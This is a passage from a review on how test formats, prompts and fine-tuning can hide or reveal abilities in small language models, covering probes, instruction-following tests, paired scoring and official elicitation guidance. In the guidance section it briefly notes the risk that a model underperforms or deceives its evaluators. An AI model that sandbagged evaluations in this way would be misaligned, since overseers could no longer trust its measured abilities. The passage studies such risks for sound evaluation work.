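They then took vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy came close to what the same method achieved in the tuned versions. This suggests that these base models could do many of the tasks once they had the right internal signal, and that tuning had improved their ability to produce that signal from an instruction. The method had little or a slightly harmful effect on the Llama 3.2 base models, so the explanation doesn't hold for every small model.

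### When a repair is evidence of masking

Patching can give a model a task that the prompt never specified. Yang and colleagues showed this with programming problems. When they moderately strengthened the heads for Python, the model wrote Python 90% of the time, although the prompt was in JavaScript. When they strengthened the heads too much, the model only repeated the word "Python".

If a patch repairs a failed prompt, that is good evidence that the model could do the task once the task was identified, but not that it understood the instruction. For example, if a patch makes a model name Tokyo after a failed instruction, the model knew the capital and the failure masked that knowledge. But the patch helped identify the task, which the model would have had to do itself to understand the instruction.

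Probe results call for more caution, because a probe adds a step that the model may be unable to perform. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the base model Pythia 6.9B through training. A probe could detect whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model's output reflected the difference. The probe had learned from labelled examples which combination of the model's internal values to use, while the model's output step was still using a different combination. The model had not yet learned to express the information, so calling this a masked ability would be hard to justify unless a prompt could bring it out.

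*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for saying that a model encodes an answer. The probe must predict the correct answer, its prediction must reverse when a small change to the question reverses that answer, and random directions in the model's activity must do no better than chance. These checks make it less likely that the probe is responding to the wording, but they don't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects.

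A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer, either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work by Nadaf on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of model and task, a function vector changed the output even though three methods, including a probe, had failed to find the answer in the model's activity.

### Is the gap wider in small models?

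Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but much of it comes from the upper end of that range. Yang and colleagues tested models from 4 to 70 billion parameters and gave their main results for one with 8 billion. Davidson and colleagues tested models from 1 to 8 billion and did not set out to study size. Two further studies compared probes with models' own answers at several sizes:

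| Task and model | Probe | Model's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a failed step, Qwen 0.5B | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Finding a failed step, Qwen 1.5B | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Finding a failed step, Qwen 7B | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Knowledge of mythology, Llama 3 1.2B | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Knowledge of mythology, Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The first task, from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), was to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. The gap grew with model size, but it should have shrunk if instruction following hid the most ability in small models. However, every score in the original percentages matches a whole number of correct answers out of 63. If the test had only 63 cases, the smallest model beat the largest by only six answers when prompted.

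In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), the source of the mythology results, the gap shrank slightly with size in all five model families that had more than one size. However, a probe's task is easier than the model's, because the probe only chooses among the labels it was trained on, while the model has to produce the right word. Villuri and colleagues' test is fairer in this respect because both the probe and the model chose between two answers. In that test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had by far the most to gain from a better way of reading its answer.

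## Is following instructions part of the ability being tested?

A patch or a better prompt can correct a failed answer by making the task clear to the model. The original failure counts against the model only if the evaluator wanted to test whether it could work out the task. That is usually part of testing an assistant but not of testing arithmetic. An evaluator can check whether a model's ability to follow instructions is separate from its ability to solve the problem by asking for something other than the right answer.

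### Right answers to the wrong request

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina gave five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the same questions with two different instructions. The standard instruction was to give the correct answer. The other was to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's true sentiment (positive or negative), or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. They used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction.

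The failure rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly under the standard instruction:

failure rate = questions with the original correct answer under both instructions / questions with the correct answer under the standard instruction

Here is how it works on ten invented arithmetic problems:

| Problems | Standard instruction | Instruction to double the answer |
|---|---|---|
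| 6 | Correct answer | The same answer, not doubled |
| 1 | Correct answer | The doubled answer |
| 1 | Correct answer | Some other number |
| 1 | Wrong answer | The correct answer, not doubled |
| 1 | Wrong answer | Some other number |

The model solves eight problems under the standard instruction. When told to double the answer, it repeats the original answer on six of them, so its failure rate is 75%. It doubles the answer correctly only once. A 75% failure rate doesn't mean that the model obeyed the other 25% of the time, because the measure doesn't count "some other number" as a failure.

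These are the real failure rates, averaged over the three wordings. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three datasets:

| Parameters | Pick a wrong option | Give the opposite sentiment | Double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 71–96% | 94–98% | 60–61% |
| 2 billion | 84–98% | 84–94% | 22–24% |
| 4 billion | 31–81% | 29–37% | 20–30% |
| 9 billion | 16–25% | 20–57% | 4–6% |
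| 27 billion | 1–4% | 2–9% | 1–18% |

The sentiment task most clearly separates following instructions from the ability to identify sentiment, because even the smallest model could do the standard version. The 0.8-billion-parameter model identified the true sentiment of 82% to 93% of the texts and the 27-billion-parameter model 90% to 99%, so an ordinary sentiment test would make them look fairly similar. But when the prompt asked for the opposite sentiment, the small model nearly always gave the true one, while the large model seldom did.

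This is close to the reverse of masking, because the small model clearly shows the skill but lacks control over when to use it. A good score on a standard test is therefore weak evidence of instruction following, since a model that would classify the text anyway can pass without using the instruction.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. On MultiArith, a set of 180 word problems, the failure rate rose from 5% at 9 billion parameters to 18% at 27 billion, although it fell or stayed low on the other two arithmetic sets. The larger model solved 97% of the problems, so its rate amounts to about 31 failures, compared with about 7 for the smaller model. The larger model may have gone back to its usual habit more often. But the smaller one solved only 78% of the problems, and the measure didn't count it as a failure if the model tried to double an answer and made a mistake.

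The same weakness may explain why the 2-billion-parameter model seems to follow instructions so much better in arithmetic than in the other tasks. On MultiArith, the two smallest models solved only about 16 and 11 problems under the standard instruction, so their failure rates there mean very little.

### Reversing an answer is harder than giving it

To give the opposite sentiment, a model has to identify the true sentiment and then reverse it. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning mode and, for the sentiment and multiple-choice tasks, read the answer from the scores for the first token of the reply. The model therefore couldn't write down the true answer before reversing it. For arithmetic, they instructed the model to return only the final answer.

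Millière and Rathkopf call this kind of limit a computational bottleneck, and cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems if they must answer at once. Their example is an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. The model had to fill in the blank in a passage about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With few repetitions the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks", and with more it ranked "glow sticks" higher.

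A small model might therefore understand the request for a reversal but be unable to carry it out in one step. Waldis and colleagues found that larger models also perform worse when the yes and no labels are swapped.

The 9-billion-parameter model could reverse a sentiment in one step, without writing anything down, but whether it did depended on the wording. On sentences from financial news, its failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. Because no rate can exceed 100%, it must have failed about 3% to 6% of the time with one wording and at least 65% of the time with each of the others. For the 0.8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was below 5 points on all three sentiment sets, so none of the wordings worked.

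That still doesn't settle why the smallest model failed. An evaluator could state the true sentiment in the prompt and ask for the opposite. If the model then succeeded, its difficulty was in combining the two steps of finding the answer and reversing it. If it still repeated the stated sentiment, it either didn't follow the request or couldn't reverse even a single word. Asking for the opposite of "positive", with no text to classify, would help tell these apart.

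On all three multiple-choice sets, the 0.8-billion-parameter model had a lower failure rate than the 2-billion-parameter model. It may have followed instructions slightly better, or its answers may have been less stable. Measuring how often answers change when only the wording of the standard instruction changes would help distinguish these explanations.

### Adding an instruction to a knowledge question

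Letting models reason in writing first removes much of the bottleneck. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) let 19 instruction-tuned models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, reason in writing before they answered. They took questions from five existing collections and first asked for the letter of the correct answer. Then they asked for its text, sometimes with a simple change, such as putting it in capitals, writing it backwards or adding one if it was a number. Other instructions asked the models to do something with the incorrect options, such as sort them.

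| Model | Accuracy when giving the letter | Average loss with other instructions, in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 33 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44% | 31 | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 31 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75% | 39 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79% | 31 | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 30 | 37.3% |

Murthy and colleagues conclude that the drop is most severe in small and medium-sized models. That is true as a share of the starting score, but in percentage points the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about as much as the one with 72 billion, so the choice of scale matters here as it did for the demand gap. The smaller model also had little knowledge to hide. It scored 36%, and guessing would score roughly a third because three of the five collections offer two options per question. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 10% even when it had to give just the letter,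 which suggests that this supposedly simple baseline was too demanding for it.

Murthy and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure by listing the wrong replies each would produce. Suppose the correct answer is "iron" and the instruction is to print it in capitals. A reply of "iron" is an instruction error, "MAGMA" is a knowledge error, and "magma" is both. This scheme classified about 80% of the errors. The smallest Qwen model made more instruction errors than knowledge errors when the instruction was to change the text. Nearly half of all replies from the smallest Llama were errors that fitted neither list.

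Some of the instructions also test other skills. Writing a word backwards is difficult for a model that processes text in tokens, so a failure may come from poor spelling. The instructions that didn't apply are better evidence about instruction following. If the prompt says to add one to a numerical answer and the answer is a word, the model only has to leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy still fell by 5% to 20% across small and large models.

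Murthy and colleagues argue that evaluators should study knowledge and instruction following together, because users need both at once. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) instead tests instruction following separately from knowledge, by giving the model a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. GPT-4o mini could apply about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

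Two abilities can affect each other even if they can be measured separately. Kutomanov also describes work by Mittal in which harder tasks made models worse at meeting requirements on answer format. The requirements also made models worse at the tasks, and one cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 27%, a far larger drop than most studies of format requirements have found.

### A memory test that some models didn't take

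Misunderstood instructions can also lead researchers to report a limit that isn't there. Psychologists use the n-back test to measure working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. In the sequence K, T, K, the last letter is a match in the 2-back version but not in the 1-back version.

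When Gong and colleagues gave this test to GPT-3.5, its performance fell sharply as n rose from 1 to 3, and they concluded that its working memory was limited to about three items, much like a person's. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and seven open-weight models (this is a different Hu from the one who worked with Frank). Each model had to name the earlier letter as well as say whether it matched, so its replies showed which letter it had looked up. Before each test, the model saw an example sequence of 24 letters with the correct replies.

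The table gives the share of letters that some of the models looked up correctly:

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Hu and Lewis looked most closely at one model from each level of performance. The weakest, Qwen1.5 14B, almost always named the previous letter, whatever the instruction. When asked to do the 2-back task, it did the 1-back task well instead. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood the instruction.

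Gemma 2 27B started the 2-back test correctly but had drifted towards 1-back answers by about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis planted 1-back answers in its earlier replies, it became more likely to keep giving them. The model had worked out the task from the examples but couldn't keep to it.

Llama 3.1 70B did so well that the researchers made the test harder. At 10-back, it named the right letter 57% of the time, and 72% when the prompt began with worked examples from 1-back up to 10-back. These results are hard to reconcile with a general limit of about three items.

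A model that names the previous letter may have understood the request but failed to find the letter two steps back, and given the nearest one instead. Hu and Lewis gave Qwen1.5 14B practice sequences of just four letters and corrected its mistakes, but in ten attempts it never got two sequences in a row right. Four letters are too few to strain its memory, though it may still have had trouble counting two places back.

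In the other experiment, each reply had to list the most recent letters before comparing them. Scores rose sharply, even for the weakest models. The letters were evidently available to them, but the new format also made the task explicit and easier. Hu and Lewis report these scores only for comparison, because people taking the test wouldn't have time to recite the letters. They rightly conclude only that misunderstanding the task, or failing to keep to it, explains at least part of the low scores. Still, the original interpretation persists in Kutomanov's review of earlier work, which treats a human-like limit on models' working memory as established.

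### Which failures should count?

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that a failure isn't evidence of a missing ability if something else kept the ability from showing. Babies look longer at an object that seems to float without support, which suggests they expect things to fall. They still drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know this, but that may only reflect poor control of their hands. Firestone wants researchers to make the same allowances for machines, and to give people and machines comparable tests.

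Millière and Rathkopf describe an unfair comparison between people and language models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

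*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should excuse people's slips when judging their competence but count every slip against a model. It allows for two ways to make the standard consistent. If something interferes with a model's grammar in certain circumstances, it may be reasonable to discount some of its errors too. Or, if people's performance is closer to their competence than linguists usually assume, human errors should also count.

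On the opposing view, an ability that appears only when a researcher structures the prompt belongs partly to the researcher. Steele and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model correctly answered questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks in a story only when the prompt set out the reasoning in two steps. Users who don't know to write that prompt will get the wrong answer almost every time, so it makes little difference to them that a researcher could have got the right one.

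Some of this disagreement goes away with a more exact definition of ability. Philosophers often analyse human abilities with a conditional, so that a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. Models may not try to do anything, but an evaluator can still ask what best explains an output. A model then has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, this holds reliably across many questions:

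if the best explanation of the output is that it was aimed at the task, then the output is correct

The background conditions include the prompt, any examples and the rule for picking tokens. The evaluator finds out what an output was aimed at by making some changes that should affect the answer and some that shouldn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". Suppose a prompt tells the model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so the model wasn't adding.

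This definition fits the n-back results well. Qwen1.5 14B was doing the 1-back task, so its replies can't show how well it would do the 2-back task. Likewise, when the smallest Qwen3.5 is asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment and gives the true one, the reply is evidence that it can classify sentiment, but little evidence about whether it could reverse a sentiment if it tried.

Taken literally, though, the definition is too generous to a model that produces no outputs aimed at the task, because such a model never breaks the condition. The evaluator therefore also has to require that a good number of replies were aimed at the task. The smallest Qwen3.5 wouldn't meet this requirement for reversing sentiment, so it is sensible to conclude only that nobody has yet shown that it can reverse sentiment.

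Researchers and users should interpret "some set of background conditions" differently. A researcher who wants to know what a model has learned can try any prompt that doesn't give away the answer. A user needs to know how the model responds to prompts people really write, so the conditions should be limited to those. When the scaffold is very elaborate, it makes more sense to credit the ability to the model and scaffold together, as a new system.

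The researcher's claim and the user's claim can both be true of the same model. The researcher treats following the instruction as a background condition, while the user counts it as part of the ability. Someone testing a customer service assistant shouldn't excuse a misunderstood request, even if a linguist studying the same model should.

### How a claim of masking could be wrong

Critics can still object that every test demands something besides the target ability, so a defender can always find another demand to blame after a failure. For example, Lewis and Mitchell reported that models failed at letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and only then did Webb and colleagues name counting as the cause. Webb and colleagues may well be right, but a result gives little support to an explanation built to fit it.

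Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the part of the system that caused the failure also helps to explain its successes. If a model counts positions whenever it solves a letter puzzle, counting is part of how it does the task and can't be an outside obstacle. Finding out whether it does requires looking inside the model. A simpler test would be to print each letter's position beside it, so the model doesn't have to count. If accuracy recovered, counting was probably the obstacle, but if it stayed low, that would be evidence against Webb and colleagues' explanation.

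Excuses of this kind have failed before. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, and for a time people could blame the shape of their throats. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee they named Nim Chimpsky. Firestone recounts that Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because removing the supposed obstacle didn't reveal the ability, it became more reasonable to conclude that the ability was missing.

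Firestone has a similar example from image recognition. Kim and colleagues trained nine neural networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance. People need about six examples to learn one of these problems, while the best network couldn't reliably beat chance after a million. The images were simple and the networks chose between the same two answers as people did, so the usual excuses for failure don't apply. Firestone admits that a gentler test might still reveal the ability, but far fewer other explanations for the failure remain.

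An evaluator can test a claim of masking in the same way by naming the demand before seeing the results, changing only that demand, and checking whether the model then passes. Hu and Frank named the demands in advance and predicted that the gap would shrink as models got larger, so the flat gaps they found for Pythia could count against their claim. Changing only one demand is harder. When they compared forced choice with free generation, the score a model would get by guessing changed too.

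Measuring the demand separately is better still, as Wiegreffe and colleagues' colour test does for answer letters. An evaluator can predict that letters will also lower the science score of a model that fails even that test. If the model passes, letters are unlikely to explain a low science score.

The last condition, passing once the demand is gone, is the easiest to meet by accident, because a prompt that removes a demand can also supply the answer. The format that made models recite the recent letters comes close to supplying it. Steele and colleagues' scaffold may also supply it, because it states Ben's belief. An evaluator could add stories in which Anna is wrong about what Ben believes, so that copying his real belief gives the wrong answer. If the model passed only when copying worked, the scaffold would have produced its success by supplying the answer rather than by revealing an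 ability the model already had.

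## Which format should an evaluator choose?

The best format depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If a small model gives "iron" a high probability after a question about the Earth's core, it probably knows something about the core, but that doesn't help a user whose program needs the answer in JSON. Evaluators mostly want to make one of these claims:

| Claim | Format that fits | Most important controls | Likely mistake |
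|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows something | Probability scoring of matched texts or answers, plus at least one other format | Chance correction, paired items | Taking a shortcut for knowledge |
| The model will do the task for a user | Written replies to the product's own prompts, in its output format | The right chat template, strict and lenient scoring | Testing with better prompts than users write |
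| The model could do the task after modest effort | The best result from several prompts, examples, tools and further training | Questions kept out of the training, a record of everything tried | Stopping too early and calling a dangerous ability absent |
| One model is better than another | The same test after the same preparation | Equal training data and equal effort | Rewarding practice with the format |

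### Showing that a model knows something

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model learned to retrieve facts in each of six formats during training. The model could do so in sentence completion and fill-in-the-blank by step 70,000, open questions by step 85,000, and multiple-choice questions by step 99,000. Negated multiple-choice questions took until step 868,000, and true-or-false judgments took until a later stage of training. A true-or-false test at step 100,000 would therefore have missed facts the model could already supply by finishing a sentence.

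Sentence completion also missed some facts. For each format, the study took facts that the model could retrieve in some other format and checked whether it could also retrieve them in that one by the expected step. It could do so for 32% of the facts with sentence completion and 72% with multiple choice. This comparison understates how well sentence completion works, because it leaves out every fact that the model retrieved that way first, and guessing may have raised the multiple-choice figure. Even so, an evaluator who used only one format would have missed many facts.

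Probability scores for matched sentences are the best starting point for testing grammar and plausibility. For testing facts, cloze scoring is a reasonable start, followed by a test that lists the options and includes worked examples.

### Testing what a user will get

A test of a product should use the product's model, instructions, sampling settings, length limit and output format. If the user's software would reject a reply, the evaluator should count it as a failure. Users seldom supply four answers to choose from, so the test should usually ask the model to write its own. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, writing for what is now the UK AI Security Institute, report that open-ended questions give a much more complete picture of a model than multiple choice alone, though they are harder to write and to grade automatically.

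The prompts should come from a sample of real requests, since most users won't spend a week improving theirs.

### Ruling out other explanations

Correcting for chance matters when a lucky guess is easier in one format than in another. But a model can score below chance if most of its replies are unreadable, and its negative corrected score then reflects its trouble with the format.

A prompt with demanding format instructions is usually also long. To find out whether the length or the instructions lower the score, an evaluator can write a control prompt of about the same length without those instructions, as Fan did by putting the contents of a long JSON schema into prose. If the original prompt asks for an answer letter, the control could list the same options but ask for the answer in words.

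Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, which marks where the user's text ends and the model's begins. Developers use different templates, and a tuned model can do badly with another model's template or with none. A base model may never have seen such markers, so plain text suits it better. An evaluator comparing a base model with its tuned version should therefore test the tuned one both with its own template and with plain text, to separate the effect of tuning from that of the template.

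The rule for finding the answer in a reply also affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, told models to put the letter of their answer in a box. If a reply had no box, they looked for the answer in its first line, because some models answer straight away. A rule can also be too lenient, such as one that accepts a reply naming every option. It helps to choose the rule before seeing the scores, check a sample of replies by hand, and report both a strict and a lenient score. The difference between them shows how many right answers the strict rule missed.

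Worked examples show a model what kind of answer to give, but they can also teach it about the subject. Examples from another subject avoid this. If five history questions raise a science score, they have helped with the format, not the science. An evaluator should also spread the correct answers evenly across the answer letters, so that the model can't gain by repeating the most common one.

### Requiring two right answers

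Evaluators can also ask every question in two ways and give credit only if both answers are right. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with problems about people standing in a line. Each problem compares neighbours ("Amy is in front of Bob") and asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The other version rewrites some of the comparisons ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles their order, so the correct answer stays the same. If R is the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right, then

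R + D + U = 1

average accuracy = R + U/2

These are the results for lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with two imaginary models for comparison. Some values follow from others that Jiang and Zhai report.

| Model | Accuracy, original and rewritten | Both right | Both wrong | One right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 70%, 72% | 55% | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81%, 73% | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56%, 53% | 33% | 24% | 43% |
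| Answers at random | 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Always answers yes | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

GPT-5-mini's answer depended on the wording in a third of the pairs, although its ability looks stable from its two accuracies. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen did only slightly better than random answers.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of this method. A model that always says yes gets both answers right on half the pairs, more than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. Jiang and Zhai deal with this by also correcting the rate of agreement between the two answers. If q is the share of answers that are yes, then

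expected agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

corrected agreement = (R + D − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Qwen3.5 9B's corrected agreement averaged 0.00 across the line lengths. The formula is undefined for a model that always answers yes, because the expected agreement is then 1.

A simpler solution is to use pairs of questions with different right answers, such as "Is Amy in front of Dan?" and "Is Dan in front of Amy?" A model that always answers yes never gets both right. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can ask each question twice, moving the correct answer to a different letter the second time. A model that always answers "A" never gets both right, and one that guesses among four options gets both right about 6% of the time.

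Paired scoring can also be too strict for testing what a model knows. Shuffling the sentences alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but rewriting all of them lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9 points and GPT-5's by another 11, so the rewritten version was evidently harder. To test knowledge, an evaluator should make both versions equally easy to read, but the harder wording belongs in a test of whether users can rely on the model however they phrase a question.

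### Training as a way to bring out an ability

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if a better prompt or a day of training could raise the score. An evaluator who wants to rule out the ability has to try both first.

Wang and Heckel's method trains the model on the benchmark itself but reveals the answer to only one question. The model attempts that question many times, and training rewards the correct attempts. The model then answers each of the other questions 32 times, and training rewards the most frequent answer. If 20 of the 32 answers to a question are 12, training makes the model more likely to answer 12, whether or not that is correct.

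This brought large gains for some small models. On a test of diagnosing patients from their medical records, Gemma 3 1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. A mathematics version of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, while a variant that already had reasoning training fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap between the two Llama models shrank from 49 points to 6. The scores before training come from other papers, so differences in the test set-up may account for part of the change.

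This training probably mostly brings out what a model can already do, because after the first question every rewarded answer comes from the model itself. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH-500 and got almost the same scores on the other half, so the models hadn't just memorised answers. A further check would be to compare each model's most common answer to each question just before the second stage with the fully trained model's answers. If the two sets were about equally accurate, the second stage added little.

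Models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead over the base models after all of them received the same training. Wang and Heckel infer that training on a stronger model's reasoning can improve reasoning itself.

Results from training on many worked solutions are harder to interpret. When Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points between collections, so a score after one round of training doesn't show the most the model can do. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes cases in which training adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability, and removing the wrapper restores the earlier behaviour. But it points out that a model can pass a test by using an irrelevant clue in its training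 data.

Jiang and Zhai's results show why evaluators should test a trained model on material that differs from its training data. After supervised training that left out "in front of" and "behind", Qwen3.5 9B scored 100% on new problems with the relations it had trained on, but it did no better than before on the two left out. Reinforcement learning that also left them out raised its accuracy on them from 56% to 81%. The supervised training had taught the model to handle particular wordings, while the reinforcement learning had either taught or brought out something more general.

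Training can also fail in ways that look like a lack of ability. When Wang and Heckel left out the single labelled question, Qwen2.5 1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies and scored 25%. An evaluator could see this by reading the replies, but not from the score alone.

Whether training revealed a skill or taught it matters less when the skill is dangerous. If a model shows the skill after a few hours of training, anyone who can download the model can get the same result. But the evaluator needs to match the training to the resources a likely misuser would have.

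### What official guidance requires

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. It classes refusals, software bugs and failures to follow simple formatting as "spurious". The evaluator must repair these and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. If a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea and there is no obvious fix, the failure counts, but only after the evaluator has tried to remove such errors on a separate set of practice tasks. Some fixes help on one task and do harm on another. For example, a model told to check every step might run out of space. When a failure has a fix of this kind, METR lets the evaluator either repair it or try to reduce such failures on the practice tasks and accept whatever remains.

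A model's habit counts as spurious only if an attentive person without special knowledge could notice and correct it. The same error should also recur in the same direction, and the repair should work on nearly all tasks. A small model's habit of always answering "A" probably qualifies. Losing track of a long schema may not, because the model may be unable to keep track of many requirements. METR warns that wrongly treating failures as spurious can lead evaluators to overestimate what a model can do. It also describes the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", since it hadn't tested whether the types of failure behave as expected.

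*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, summarises the institute's checklist for its own researchers. They must set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test material out of any training. They must also fix glaring failures, give the model suitable tools, try all the prompting techniques that might help, and report both positive and negative results. According to UK AISI, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

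In the European Union, the relevant document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) from 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, which probably leaves out most small ones. Companies that sign the code recognise that they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

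The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's appendix on elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, and must limit the risk that the model underperforms or deceives the evaluator. Their effort must match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. Examples of elicitation methods include prompts, tools, fine-tuning and extra computing time.

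All this guidance is meant to avoid underestimating risk. Applying METR's rule on formatting to a booking program would be a mistake, because a reply in the wrong format means no booking.

### Giving every model the same training

Comparing models raises a different problem, because some have been trained more than others on the kind of test in use. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task". For example, a developer might include instructions and answers in a base model's training data. This isn't cheating, since the data needn't include any of the test questions.

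Researchers studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same material before retesting it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage disappeared on both tests.

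The answer format explains much of the difference between newer and older models on MMLU. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used cloze scoring instead of letters, the newer models were no better than the older ones. They first tested ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag with cloze scoring, and the newer models gained a large advantage only when they switched the format to letters. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there was no sign that they knew more.

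To study size, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, and C is the amount of computation used in training, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Models score at chance until log C reaches c, and α is how steeply accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage.

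Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to appear suddenly above a certain scale. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After the models trained on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M, which lowered the threshold by a factor of about 17. Larger models still did better, but the sudden jump had largely gone, and a straight line between accuracy and the logarithm of computing power now explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%.

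This is some of the best evidence that a test format can hide what small models know. Multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks are unlikely to have taught the models all 57 of MMLU's subjects, and cloze scores also rise more smoothly with scale. The GSM8K result shows that older models could catch up, but it is weaker evidence that they already had the skill, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model a lot of mathematics.

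Before the extra training, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU. Afterwards, the Pythia models did about as well as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, relative to the computing power used to train them. Hu and Frank had suggested that Pythia struggled with demanding tests because it was trained on relatively little text. The kind of text may matter too, since Pythia's training data probably contained few questions and answers like those in MMLU.

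The extra training has to resemble the test. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, this training reduced the newer models' advantage by only 19%. Most of the training questions had four options, so the models had little practice with letters after D. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test to four options, the remaining advantage was no longer significant. They found much the same overall pattern in 36 instruction-tuned models.

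*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) trains models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a task and uses the same shift to predict the scale at which models will succeed when given only a few examples.

Equal training also makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, training each model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it. This raised the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks put two models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. However, the study left out six benchmarks where training had odd effects, for instance because it failed to improve more than a fifth of the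 models. Agreement might be lower on benchmarks like those.

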